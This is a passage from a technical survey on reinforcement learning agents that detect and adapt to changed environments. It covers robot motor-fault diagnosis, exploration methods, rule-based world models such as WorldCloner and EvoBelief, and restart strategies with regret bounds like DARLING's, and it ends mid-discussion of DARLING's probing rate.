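*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes a method for a robot that has time for a few tests before it learns what its next task will be. The method assumes that at most one motor has weakened. The designers prepare a library of short test movements, each driving one motor. For each movement, they predict how the robot would respond when healthy and with a reference fault, such as the motor at 35% strength.

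The robot performs a test and calculates a score:

score = (r · h) / ‖h‖

Here r is the observed response minus the healthy prediction, and h is the predicted effect of the reference fault. The score is high when the response differs from the healthy prediction in the direction a weak motor would cause.

Calibration runs measure how often each range of scores occurs in a healthy robot and with each possible fault. After a test, the robot multiplies its current probability for each of these conditions by how often the observed range occurs under that condition, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose it starts with 80% for a healthy arm and 10% each for a weak elbow and a weak wrist. It tests the wrist and gets a score in the top range, which occurs 60% of the time with a weak wrist and 5% of the time otherwise. The probability of a weak wrist rises to 57%, while a healthy arm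 falls to 38% and a weak elbow to 5%.

The robot chooses the test that is expected to reduce risk the most per unit of resources used. The risk calculation gives more weight to motors that future tasks are likely to need.

The same response also indicates how weak the motor is. On a scale from 0 (healthy, strength 1) to 1 (the reference fault, strength 0.35), a reading of 0.5 suggests a strength of about 0.68. The robot uses this reading only if the test result is more likely with the fault than without it. The estimate doesn't affect which motor the robot suspects or when the alarm goes off, so a bad estimate can't cause a false alarm. After an alarm, the robot can make a few more test movements to refine the estimate.

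### Correcting the policy or handing over

To compensate for a weak motor, the robot multiplies its commands by a factor c. If it is certain that the strength is 0.35, c is 1/0.35, or 2.86. If it is uncertain, it treats the strength as a random quantity G and uses the factor with the smallest expected squared error:

c = E[G] / E[G²]

If the motor is equally likely to be healthy or at 35% strength, the compensation factor c is only 1.20. It stays low because nearly tripling the commands to a healthy motor would cause a larger error than leaving a weak one uncorrected. Motors also have a maximum command, so at 35% strength, full compensation works only for commands up to 35% of that maximum.

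For each possible task, a set of world models then predicts the corrected policy's return. The predictions have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which reflects both disagreement between the models and the remaining doubt about the fault. The robot calculates a lower bound on the return:

L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

The designers choose α, the acceptable probability that the return falls below L. With α = 0.10, L is μ − 3σ. The robot uses the corrected policy if L reaches a required level and otherwise switches to a fallback. If the required return is 0.85, a predicted return of 0.95 passes when σ = 0.02, because L is 0.89, but fails when σ = 0.05, because L is 0.80.

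This formula holds for any distribution with the given mean and standard deviation, but it may not hold if the world models' estimates of those two numbers are wrong.

### Results on simulated robots

The main experiment used six simulated bodies, with 50 trials for each of five random seeds. In 80% of trials, one unused motor dropped to 35% strength. The robot could run one eight-step test every five rounds, so it had roughly three to seven chances to test between the fault and the announcement of its next task. Each test step carried a penalty of 0.01. The next task was to reproduce the movement a healthy robot makes when it drives one particular motor. The researchers compared their method with seven other ways of choosing tests and set the alarms to go off in about 5% of healthy trials.

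| Body | Motors that might fail | Faults detected | Best alternative | Return | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |

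Detection falls as the number of motors rises, probably because a few tests can't cover 16 motors. In a separate experiment on four of the bodies, detection was 20% with two opportunities after the fault and 69% with six.

The returns in the table are a poor measure of the damage from a missed fault, because they average over all possible next tasks and only one of those needs the weak motor. On the Humanoid, the method with the highest return detected no faults. Another comparison, which seems to count only the affected task, shows a clearer benefit, with an average return of 0.940 on four bodies compared with 0.799 for the best alternative.

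At most 10% of returns should have fallen below the lower bounds, but about 15% did on four of the bodies, and 27% did on two simulated walkers with fault strengths that the calibration runs had not included. If the predictions had been accurate and followed a bell curve, a return would fall three or more standard deviations below the mean about once in 740 cases. The world models were therefore probably much too confident or too optimistic.

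Ignoring strength readings that don't support a fault made the robot more cautious but improved the bounds only slightly. On the same two walkers, this rule raised the share of cases in which the robot switched to the fallback from 15% to 64%, and reduced the share of broken bounds from 29% to 27%.

The method also helps little with several kinds of fault. Across eleven simpler simulated machines, it estimated the correction best when the fault was at least as severe as the reference fault, but was only average for milder faults, whose effects are hard to distinguish from noise. It ranked fifth of eight on a battery pack, where the response depends on the charge. In a power grid, the correction sometimes required a generator to change its output faster than it could. In an inventory task where suppliers delivered only part of each order, the method wrongly certified more contracts as ready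 than the best alternative.

Better diagnosis did not always lead to better decisions overall. In one set of tests that included healthy robots, the method lost more return than the best alternative at all four fault strengths, for example 0.81 against 0.76 when the motor was at 20%. All the experiments are simulations, and in the main one each test movement starts from a saved state, which a working robot can't simply go back to.

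### When a better route opens up

A beneficial change can be dormant too, as when lava becomes safe but the agent always walks round it.

Efficient learners are especially likely to miss such changes because they soon try inferior options only rarely. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) concerns learners that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Under UCB, a standard method, the number of times the learner tries an inferior option grows only with the logarithm of time, which is too slow to detect when that option improves. Methods for changing environments therefore usually force the learner to try every option regularly.

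Occasional random actions may not be enough to find a new route that takes several unfamiliar steps. If an agent picks at random among four actions 10% of the time, it takes each action it doesn't prefer 2.5% of the time. It takes a specific sequence of three such actions about once in 64,000 attempts.

Sutton's bonus for long-untried actions makes sequences that include them more attractive to a planning agent. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski explain that calculating the ideal balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows is generally intractable, so they derive approximate bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world. They tested these bonuses in mazes with movable barriers.

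A world model alone doesn't solve the problem. In one of Balloch's experiments, DreamerV2 never found the path across the safe lava. Its model had presumably learned that lava was deadly, so practising inside the model would only have confirmed that the detour was best.

### Eleven exploration methods on five changes

Balloch's comparison of plain PPO with ten exploration methods used ten runs per method in grid worlds and five in a walking task. The methods encourage exploration in different ways:

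- NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights.
- RE3 rewards the agent for visiting a wide spread of states.
- DIAYN rewards it for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart.
- ICM rewards it when its own actions have results that a model predicts badly.
- NGU discourages it from returning to familiar states, both within an episode and over the whole of training.

The table shows the average number of steps, in millions, to reach 95% of the maximum return after four of the changes. It includes only runs that recovered.

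| Change | Fastest | Plain PPO | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | NoisyNets, 0.97 | 1.50 | NGU, 1.58 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | RE3, 0.90 | 2.56 | ICM, 7.58 |
| Deadly lava replaces walls | RE3, 0.41 | 0.65 | ICM, 0.77 |
| The walker's thighs double in length | DIAYN, 1.66 | 3.40 | RIDE, 5.18 |

The ranking depended heavily on the change. RE3 was fastest after both lava changes in the table, though few of its runs recovered when harmless lava became deadly. It came tenth of eleven in the walking task. NGU was slowest after the key swap but second fastest when lava replaced walls. The differences after that last change are uncertain because the standard deviations were often more than half the average.

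The fifth change made deadly lava safe. Recovery time is of little use here because the old detour around it already earned nearly the maximum reward, so the evidence comes mainly from the learning curves. According to Balloch, DIAYN, RE3 and RIDE (which rewards actions with large effects) did well, while NoisyNets, NGU, ICM and GIRL did not reliably find the shortcut. The tables don't fully support this division, because NGU and GIRL reached the target in every run, and plain PPO had a higher Tr-AUC, the score that combines performance before and after the change, than RE3 or RIDE.

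NoisyNets scored lowest on that measure, with 0.77 compared with 0.97 for DIAYN. An agent that kept using the detour should have scored well above 0.77, so some NoisyNets runs probably got worse at the task instead of just missing the shortcut.

Balloch concludes that randomness and rewards for diverse experience help most consistently, and that diversity matters more when a shortcut opens. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), another paper on the comparison, likewise reports that some features help with many changes and others only with particular ones. The evidence for randomness is thin because it comes from only two methods, and one of them, DIAYN, also rewards diversity.

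Balloch suggests that ICM may do badly because it ignores changes that the agent's actions did not cause. But an agent experiences the new lava by stepping on it, so this explanation doesn't obviously fit. Designers often reduce exploration as training progresses. Balloch expects that if exploration had been reduced in these experiments, most or even all of the eleven methods might have ignored the safe lava, since an agent settled into a routine would have nothing to prompt it to check the lava again.

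### How often to probe and when to stop

More probing shortens the delay but costs reward even when nothing has changed. Suppose the agent spends a share ε of its steps on probes, each probe costs c, and an undetected change costs d per step. If changes come every L steps and detection takes n probes, the cost per change is roughly

cεL + dn/ε

The first term is the loss from probing and the second is the loss from delayed detection. The total is smallest when ε = √(dn/cL). With n = 7, L = 100,000 and c = d, the agent should probe on about one step in 120, and detection takes about 840 steps. If changes happen a quarter as often, the agent should probe half as often.

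An agent seldom knows how often the rules will change. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) removes the need to know by probing less often the longer the rules stay stable, and *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* extends the idea to options whose states evolve. The drawback is that the agent takes longer to detect a change that follows a long stable period. In DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues instead schedule whole episodes for probing.

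Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, increase the probing rate after each alarm. For a task of T rounds with N actions to probe, the rate in the kth stretch is

α = √(kN) / (2√T ln² T)

The agent tries each of the N actions once, then returns to normal behaviour until N/α rounds have passed since the cycle began. In the experiments with linear rewards, N is 10 and each run lasts T = 50,000 rounds. With these values, the first cycle would last about 166,000 rounds, so the agent probes at the start and again only after an alarm. The tested version also monitors the agent's ordinary choices, and this monitoring probably accounts for most of its detections in this setting.

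The agent can use fewer probes by choosing actions that test several items at once. If it selects three of 12 items and sees each item's reward, four probes are enough to check all 12. If it sees only the total, a rise in one item's reward can cancel a fall in another's, so testing every item once isn't enough. With eight items, the researchers used eight carefully chosen combinations, although three would have included every item at least once.

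An agent can probe before every decision if probing has no consequences, as in AdaExploreBench, where language models could try invented cases. A robot can limit the risk by making small movements. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, larger test movements gave better estimates of a motor's strength, but beyond a moderate size they hardly improved the return on the affected task. Other probes, such as stepping into lava, can't be made safer by making them smaller. In a simulator, a wrong guess about such a hazard only ends one episode, but it could destroy a real robot, so operators should inspect the hazard some other way or accept the longer route around it.

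Testing should stop when the information from the next probe is unlikely to justify running it, but a lack of alarms doesn't mean the robot has no fault. In the main experiment, the chance of a fault was 80% before any tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a Swimmer with no alarm had a 2% chance of a fault, while a Humanoid with no alarm still had a 78% chance. A task that depends on one of the Humanoid's untested motors should therefore go to a person or to a fallback that doesn't need that motor.

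## Working out which rule has changed

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. Working out what has changed is called characterization. After the yellow and blue keys swap roles, nearly everything the agent has learned is still true. The walls haven't moved, the goal is still behind the door, and the pick-up command still picks things up. If the agent can work out that only the lock has changed, it can correct that one rule and keep the rest of its knowledge instead of relearning everything.

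Even capable agents do better when told what has changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models that complete computer tasks by typing commands. The researchers altered each task to break an assumption behind the usual solution, for example by making a folder read-only. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest of three task sets and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the hardest. When the instructions stated what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the agents recovered a substantial part of the loss. Without this information, they had often seen evidence of the change but failed to find its cause, and the weaker ones kept repeating approaches that had failed. The altered versions were separate tasks, so the study doesn't show how agents cope when a task changes partway through.

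The robot that tested its motors chose its diagnosis from a list of faults its designers had prepared. Other agents summarize the current situation in a hidden vector. A third kind stores its knowledge of the world as explicit rules, which it can correct one at a time.

### World models made of rules

Peng and colleagues built an early agent of this kind for *Monopoly*. It keeps a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts such as the price of Baltic Avenue, and a second graph of if-then rules. When a fact or rule no longer matches the game, the agent uses the mismatch both to detect the change and to identify it.

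An independent team invented altered versions of the game and kept the details secret. The agent detected 73.8% of the changes, each in a single step, with no false alarms. When the researchers changed property prices or rents in a separate test, the agent's win rate against a scripted opponent fell from about 48% to 25%. With the graph of facts as an extra input, the agent's win rate recovered to about 50%, and it did so sooner than the same algorithm without the graph. The researchers also proposed letting the agent practise in imaginary games generated from the corrected rules, but hadn't yet tested this.

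Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, tested the idea with an agent called WorldCloner. It combines a neural-network policy, trained with PPO, with a world model made of rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and an effect. For example:

- Condition: the agent is in front of the locked door and carries the yellow key.
- Action: unlock.
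- Effect: the door is no longer locked.

For numerical features such as position, the condition is a range that covers every value at which the agent has seen the rule work. For features such as colour, it is a list of exact values. After each step, the learning procedure compares the result with the existing rules and does one of four things:

1. If a rule predicted the result correctly, it changes nothing.
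2. If a rule has the right action and effect but its condition doesn't cover the current state, it relaxes the condition until it does.
3. If a rule's condition and action match but its effect is wrong, it splits the condition to leave out the current state and records what actually happened.
4. If no existing rule fits, it adds a new one that covers only the current state.

Suppose the agent has moved forward successfully in columns 1 to 3 of the grid, and then in column 6. The rule now covers columns 1 to 6, although the agent has never tried columns 4 and 5. If it later hits a wall in column 4, it splits the rule into one range for columns 1 to 3 and another for columns 5 and 6, and adds a new rule that moving forward in column 4 has no effect. Relaxing a rule to cover untried cases lets the agent learn from few examples, but some of its guesses will be wrong. In an empty grid, the rules'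 predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps.

Once WorldCloner has mastered the task, its policy and rules stop changing. It then signals a change when the same rule fails twice in a row or when predictions fail on repeated visits to the same state. Balloch chose the threshold of two as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes, but reports no rates for either.

### Repairing the key rule

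After the key swap, WorldCloner fetches the yellow key as usual and tries it in the lock. The rule predicts that the door will unlock, but it stays locked. A second failure in a row sets off the alarm, and WorldCloner resumes learning.

The rule for the yellow key covered only this situation, so splitting it leaves nothing and the procedure deletes it. Under a new rule, using the yellow key here has no effect. The rules for walking, turning and picking up keys stay the same.

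The policy then trains on 60% real and 40% imagined experience. In the imagined experience, the agent repeatedly reaches the door with the yellow key and fails to open it, so it learns to value that position less and starts to try other actions. Eventually the agent takes the blue key to the real door and opens it. The procedure adds a rule for the blue key, and the agent can then practise the whole new route in imagination.

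The agent can't discover the new rule through imagination. The corrected model predicts that the yellow key will fail, but it contains no rule for the blue key until the agent has tried it. This helps explain why the full recovery took almost a million steps, even though correcting the old rule took only a couple of failed attempts.

The table shows how many million steps in the changed environment each agent needed to reach 95% of its final return, averaged over three runs.

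| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 0.98 | 0.53 | 2.25 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 0.083 | Never | 0.139 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 1.07 | 1.05 | 2.08 |

DreamerV2 has no explicit rules, but it recovered from the key swap in just over half as many steps as WorldCloner. An agent can therefore adapt quickly without a readable account of which rule changed. However, DreamerV2 used far more computation, making 382 million policy updates compared with WorldCloner's 1.63 million.

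DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the safe lava, even in runs of 2.5 million steps. According to Balloch, WorldCloner and PPO found it because their actions varied slightly. WorldCloner's rules helped it use the shortcut once it was found, but didn't lead it there. Even so, both agents took more than 25,000 steps to react.

WorldCloner's advantage over PPO is less impressive given Balloch's comparison of exploration methods, in which PPO with NoisyNets recovered from a key swap about as quickly as WorldCloner. The two experiments may have used some different settings, though. Three runs per method is also very few, especially as Balloch reports high variance for both WorldCloner and DreamerV2 after the key swap and after the lava became deadly.

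The test environments suited the rule learner. They were 8-by-8 grids where actions had predictable results, and WorldCloner's rule model received the exact type, colour and position of every object. Balloch warns that a robot with complex continuous movements would probably need a very large number of rules.

### Hypotheses that have to pass tests

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model for general knowledge and a separate store of rules for knowledge specific to the current environment. The language model's weights stay fixed, so all learning takes place in the store. A hypothesis has almost the same form as a WorldCloner rule: if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, then consequence Y follows.

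The agent forms a hypothesis when a result contradicts its prediction, or when something it doesn't know would affect its next decision. It can consider several explanations at once. If a key suddenly fails, for instance, the lock may need a different key, the lock may be broken, or the unlock command may have stopped working. Opening the door with another key would rule out the last two. If every key failed, the agent would need a different test, such as trying the command on another door.

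Evidence comes from ordinary actions or from deliberate experiments. EvoBelief runs an experiment only if the result could change what it does next, and it fixes in advance what would count for or against each hypothesis. A test is inconclusive if the required condition didn't hold or the result was unclear. The evidence then determines a hypothesis's status:

- Promoted: it has support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects, and it can now guide predictions and plans. The event that suggested the hypothesis doesn't count, and at least one piece of support must come from a decision the hypothesis didn't influence.
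- Narrowed: a counterexample has restricted it to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports.
- Demoted: the remaining evidence is too weak for it to guide decisions, but later support can restore it.
- Retired: repeated counterexamples have left it with no support.

In the grid-world tests, ordinary code builds the rules from records of what happened, decides their status, and links promoted rules into plans. The language model proposes actions and predicts their results, but it can't promote a rule itself. WorldCloner has to retrain a neural network after correcting a rule, whereas EvoBelief can use a newly promoted rule at its next decision.

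### The silent key switch

Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief on sequences of 40 episodes in a two-room grid. The agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the far room. The door is red, but the red key never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the last 20, and the agent gets no notice of the switch.

In the basic version, the agent only has to find the right key. In the "closed-door" version, it can lift the box only if its hands are empty and the door is shut behind it. In the "two-stage" version, the key unlocks the door, but the agent must then put the key down and operate the door again to open it. These extra rules stay the same throughout.

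Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with two other systems, running all three with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Frozen WM uses no learned rules. WorldEvolver, from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), uses its prediction errors to learn written rules, such as that examining an object doesn't move it. The table shows the percentage of episodes each system solved before and after the switch. Each figure is based on 60 episodes.

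| Version | Frozen WM | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.3 → 50.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 83.3 → 78.3 |
| Closed-door | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| Two-stage | 1.7 → 0 | 6.7 → 16.7 | 78.3 → 81.7 |

EvoBelief solved far more episodes than the other systems, but the comparison reveals little about which system recovers best. In the two harder versions, the others failed nearly every episode before the switch, so the switch could hardly lower their success rates. EvoBelief's rise from 61.7% to 95.0% is also a misleading measure of recovery, because the first half includes the episodes in which it was still learning about the box and the door.

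In one closed-door sequence, EvoBelief promoted a rule in episode 5 that the blue key opens the door, then retired it within three decisions because the rule ignored whether the door was locked. A more precise rule replaced it in episode 6 and worked until episode 20. After the switch, this rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and two failures in separate episodes were enough to cancel its old support. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 by experimenting and using the language model's own suggestions, and it promoted a rule for the green key in episode 26.

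The researchers had used the sequences for the two harder versions while developing the system. On new sequences, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes overall, about ten points lower than before, compared with 1.3% for Frozen WM. It solved 63.3% of the episodes before the switch and 75.8% of those after it. When the researchers also changed the names of all the colours and rooms, EvoBelief solved 80.8% and Frozen WM 7.1%, so the rules didn't depend on familiar names. Each test used only three random seeds per version of the task. The 40 episodes in a sequence share one store of rules, so they are not independent trials.

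### Which parts of EvoBelief matter

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Success fell from 79.2% to 0.4% without learned rules. It also fell to 0.4% without experiments, because the system never gathered enough independent support for the crucial rules.

In another variant, EvoBelief formed and tested rules as usual but never carried out the plans based on them. It still solved 57.1% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same sequences. Much of the success therefore came from the experiments, which often moved the agent towards the goal while testing a rule. In one episode, 11 of the agent's 12 decisions were experimental steps. Planning with the rules helped most in the closed-door version, where the solution is a long chain of actions.

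Requiring independent support before promoting a rule made almost no difference overall. A version that trusted a rule after its first success solved 68.3% of episodes. The researchers note that actions in this environment always have the same effect, so a second confirmation adds little. None of these variants removed the ability to retire rules, so the experiments don't show how much retiring rules helped after the switch.

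A retired rule isn't a reliable sign that the world has changed, either. Across six development sequences, each with one real change, EvoBelief retired 845 versions of rules. Most of these had probably been too broad or wrong from the start, like the first blue-key rule. This is fine for an agent that only needs to repair its model, but an operator who treated every retirement as a change in the world would get many false alarms.

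### Noticing that an effect has stopped

The key swap combines two changes, since the yellow key stops working and the blue key starts. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested such changes separately in business software, where editing a record can trigger hidden rules, such as one that multiplies quantity by unit cost to update a total. An agent first learned as many of the 25 rules as it could. The researchers then modified one rule, added another and finally removed a third one, without telling the agent.

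With each of three language models, the agent corrected the modified rule and learned the added one, but it never dropped the removed rule. It had edited the relevant fields between one and eight times, depending on the model, and had seen the total stay empty each time. It had even read a list of active rules that didn't include the removed one.

The agent tried to explain changes it saw, but it did not check whether an expected change had failed to appear. WorldCloner and EvoBelief both record a prediction before acting and compare it with the result, so if a door they expected to open stays shut, that counts as evidence that a rule has changed.

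The study also measured the benefit of selective repair by comparing agents that kept their rules after each change with agents that started again. The researchers scored each agent on how well the changes it predicted overlapped with the real ones. With the model Gemma-4-31B, the agent that kept its rules scored 94.3 after the addition. The agent that started again scored 70.5, because it had to rediscover everything with the same number of actions. After the removal, the agent that started again scored higher, by 90.2 to 79.9. The other two models showed the same reversal. Keeping old knowledge therefore helps only if the agent can also identify what is no longer true.

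Rules that forbid an action are especially hard to unlearn. *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz) describes an agent that learns which actions have had harmful results and then blocks them, even when exploring at random. It starts learning new rules when its total reward per episode falls below a threshold. If deadly lava became safe, this agent's reward wouldn't fall and its rule would keep it off the lava, so it would have no way to discover the change.

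### What a noisy environment requires

In WorldCloner's tests and EvoBelief's key-switch test, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a single failed prediction proves that a rule is wrong or incomplete. If a lock sometimes jams, WorldCloner's alarm, which needs only two failed predictions in a row, will keep going off even though nothing has changed.

Balloch suggests that WorldCloner could represent a lock that sometimes jams with several rules that have the same condition but different effects. The published update procedure doesn't seem to allow this, because it splits a rule whenever the effect differs. Each time the lock jammed, the procedure would remove the rule that the key opens it, and the next success would restore that rule.

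Older work on planning offers a better format for rules. In *Learning Probabilistic Relational Dynamics for Multiple Tasks* (2012), each rule lists several possible outcomes with their probabilities, plus a "noise" outcome for rare effects too complicated to describe. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) gives an example of such an effect, in which a robot grabs a blue cube and pushes everything else off the table. An agent using these rules can treat a failure as evidence about a rule's probabilities instead of as a refutation of the rule.

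The agent can then weigh the evidence for each rule separately, much as CUSUM does for a single stream, instead of counting violations. Suppose the yellow key normally fails 10% of the time but would fail 99% of the time if someone had changed the lock. Each failure multiplies the odds of a changed lock by 9.9, while each success divides them by 90.

Smaller changes take longer to confirm, as Lorden's limit implies. Similarly, Peng and colleagues note that an agent playing *Monopoly* must watch the distribution of rolls for some time before a change to the dice becomes clear.

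Promoting a hypothesis also requires a statistical test, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a useless action appears to work 10% of the time, it will succeed in two out of two tries by luck once in 100 cases. EvoBelief formed 639 hypotheses in its six development sequences. If all of them had been false and each had received two such tries, about six would have passed.

Retiring a rule by mistake can do just as much harm. An early version of EvoBelief failed all six of its plant-growing tasks, partly because it had retired a correct rule.

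*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a way to learn probabilistic rules from limited experience in a stochastic environment. The method explains each observation using only the rules whose conditions apply, so the agent doesn't have to reconsider its whole model every time. The agent would still need a test for whether a rule's probabilities had shifted, and enough relevant observations to run it.

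Larger environments also leave more rules undiscovered, and an agent can't notice a change to a rule it never learned. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the agent's format could express 20 of the original 25 rules, but the agent found only 14 or 15 of them before the first change, mainly because it never tried the actions that would have revealed the others.

Any failure might also be caused by an error in perception. If a camera-based agent mistakes a green key for a blue one, the door will stay shut even though the lock and the rule for the blue key are unchanged. The agent has to consider whether it misread the colour before it discards the rule. WorldCloner and EvoBelief did not face this problem in the grid worlds, where the labels were always correct.

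## Discarding old experience: restarts, sliding windows and their guarantees

WorldCloner and EvoBelief can correct one rule and keep the rest. Most reinforcement learning agents can't, because they store experience as averages or values that don't show which rules they depend on. After a change, such an agent can either keep its old data, which now mislead it, or discard them and relearn even what is still true.

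Suppose an action has succeeded in 90% of 1,000 trials, and the only alternative succeeds 60% of the time. A rule change then cuts the first action's success rate to 30%. If the agent averages all its data, its estimate for that action stays above 60% for another 1,000 trials, until it has as much new data as old. The longer the old rules lasted, the longer the agent keeps choosing the wrong action. Discarding the old data fixes this, but if the rules haven't changed, the agent loses 1,000 useful trials.

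### Four ways to forget

Discounting gives each observation less weight as it ages. If the weight shrinks by 2% with every new trial, the estimate in the example falls below 60% after about 35 trials. But the estimate never becomes more precise than an average over about 100 trials, however long the rules stay the same.

A sliding window keeps only the latest observations and weights them equally. While the rules hold, a window of 100 trials is about as precise as the discounted average. After the change, its estimate takes about 50 trials to fall below 60%. After 100 trials, the window contains no old data, whereas the discounted average still gives old data 13% of the weight. Domingues, Menard and colleagues (2021), in *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, describe a more general weighting scheme that covers both methods.

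Scheduled restarts erase all the agent's data at fixed times, for example every 1,000 trials. If the rules change 700 trials after a restart, the next restart clears the old data 300 trials later. In the worst case, the agent keeps choosing the wrong action for about 500 trials. It also has to start from nothing every 1,000 trials, even when the rules haven't changed.

The last strategy restarts only after an alarm. The CUSUM detector described earlier needs about seven trials to detect this drop and gives a false alarm about once in 5,300 trials. That detector was given both success rates in advance, but a detector that has to estimate them needs more data.

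To choose a good discount rate, window length or restart interval, the designer has to know roughly how often or how much the rules will change. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) proves a guarantee for a sliding-window method when the designer knows a limit on the total amount of change. It then adds a second layer that tunes the method without this knowledge.

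With detection, the designer doesn't need to know when, how often or how much the rules will change, but the guarantees usually assume the detector can catch the changes. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) examines what happens when a restart method misses some of them.

### Dynamic regret and the square-root bound

Researchers compare these strategies by dynamic regret, the return lost against a player who always uses the best policy for the rules currently in force. Over T episodes it is

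R(T) = Σₜ [V*ₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the starting state of episode t, V*ₜ is the expected return of the best policy under that episode's rules, and Vₜ is the expected return of the policy the agent used. In the earlier example, the best possible return after the key swap is 0.80. If the agent earns 0.10 per episode for 100 episodes, its regret is 100 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 70.

The best known guarantees grow with √(NT), where N is the number of changes. A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Under fixed rules, a good learner's regret over n episodes grows with about √n, because it makes fewer mistakes as it learns. If N changes divide the run into about N equal stretches and the agent restarts exactly at each change, the total is

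N × √(T/N) = √(NT)

An agent that restarts every W episodes pays √W for each of its T/W restarts. Each change can also cost it up to W episodes of acting on old data, so the total is about

T/√W + NW

The best W is (T/2N)^(2/3), and total regret then grows with N^(1/3)T^(2/3). For 50,000 episodes and ten changes, ignoring constants, scheduled restarts give a regret of about 5,500, compared with about 700 for restarts exactly at the changes. The designer also has to know N to choose W.

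Dividing √(NT) by T gives a bound on the average loss per episode, √(N/T). This bound halves with four times as many episodes and the same number of changes, and doubles with four times as many changes in the same number of episodes. The agent's average performance is therefore guaranteed to approach the best possible as long as changes become rare relative to the number of episodes. If the rules keep changing every 100 episodes, N grows in proportion to T and the bound does not shrink.

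### How DARLING decides to start again

DARLING, which Gerogiannis and colleagues published in April 2026, adds change detection and restarts to an existing learning algorithm. It sets aside some episodes for random actions and records the rewards and transitions in many separate streams. Whenever a stream receives a new observation, DARLING tests that stream for a shift in its average. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING waits until the episode ends, then deletes all the records and restarts the learning algorithm from scratch.

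With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, DARLING's regret is at most about

√(SAH³NT)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The bound that MASTER, the earlier leading method, claims for the same setting is H times larger.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which they believe is the first for this setting. For every algorithm, there is an environment in which its regret is at least some constant times √(SAH³NT). In the environments they construct, the agent moves down a tree of states and chooses an action at one of the leaves. Almost every choice leads to reward half the time. One choice has a slightly better chance, ½ + ε, and in some stretches a hidden choice has a chance of ½ + 2ε. The agent needs about 1/ε² tries to recognize the hidden choice, and the researchers put it where the algorithm tries least often. They make ε small enough that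 the agent can't reliably find the hidden choice before the next change, but large enough that missing it adds substantially to regret.

The rule changes in this proof come at fixed, evenly spaced times, so the limit applies even to an agent that knows when they will happen.

### What the guarantee assumes

DARLING's upper bound assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability p. (At the first step, this can only apply to the starting state.) In many environments p is tiny. If reaching a room takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four actions, random behaviour reaches it about once in a million attempts.

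The changes must also be far enough apart for DARLING to collect observations before and after each one. If it probes in a fraction α of episodes, collecting n observations in one stream takes roughly An/(pα) episodes. DARLING may miss a change that comes sooner, or mix its data with data from the previous change.

In some systems, an agent can detect changes without probing. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) considers a controller that keeps a system's output steady. An ideal controller leaves only unpredictable noise in the output, so extra variation suggests that the system has changed. For changes that produce this extra variation, regret can grow with the logarithm of time instead of its square root.

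### DARLING's experiments

The researchers tested DARLING on ten simulated tasks, each lasting 50,000 episodes. Five were small tabular tasks with 10 to 84 states, and five were linear MDPs, in which transitions and rewards are weighted sums of known features. In one tabular task, the agent walks through four rooms containing two goals, worth 1 and 0.25, and the values swap at each change. The changes came at random times, averaging between 9 and 659 per run.

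DARLING earned the highest total reward in every setting with sudden changes, ahead of MASTER and of methods tuned to the expected amount of change. It also did well when the rules drifted gradually. Almost all the experiments broke the proof's assumptions about reachability and spacing, so they suggest that DARLING can work when those assumptions fail, but they don't test its guarantee.

It is less clear how much of this success came from restarts. The published probing rate before the first restart is

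α = √(SAH) / (2√T ln² T)

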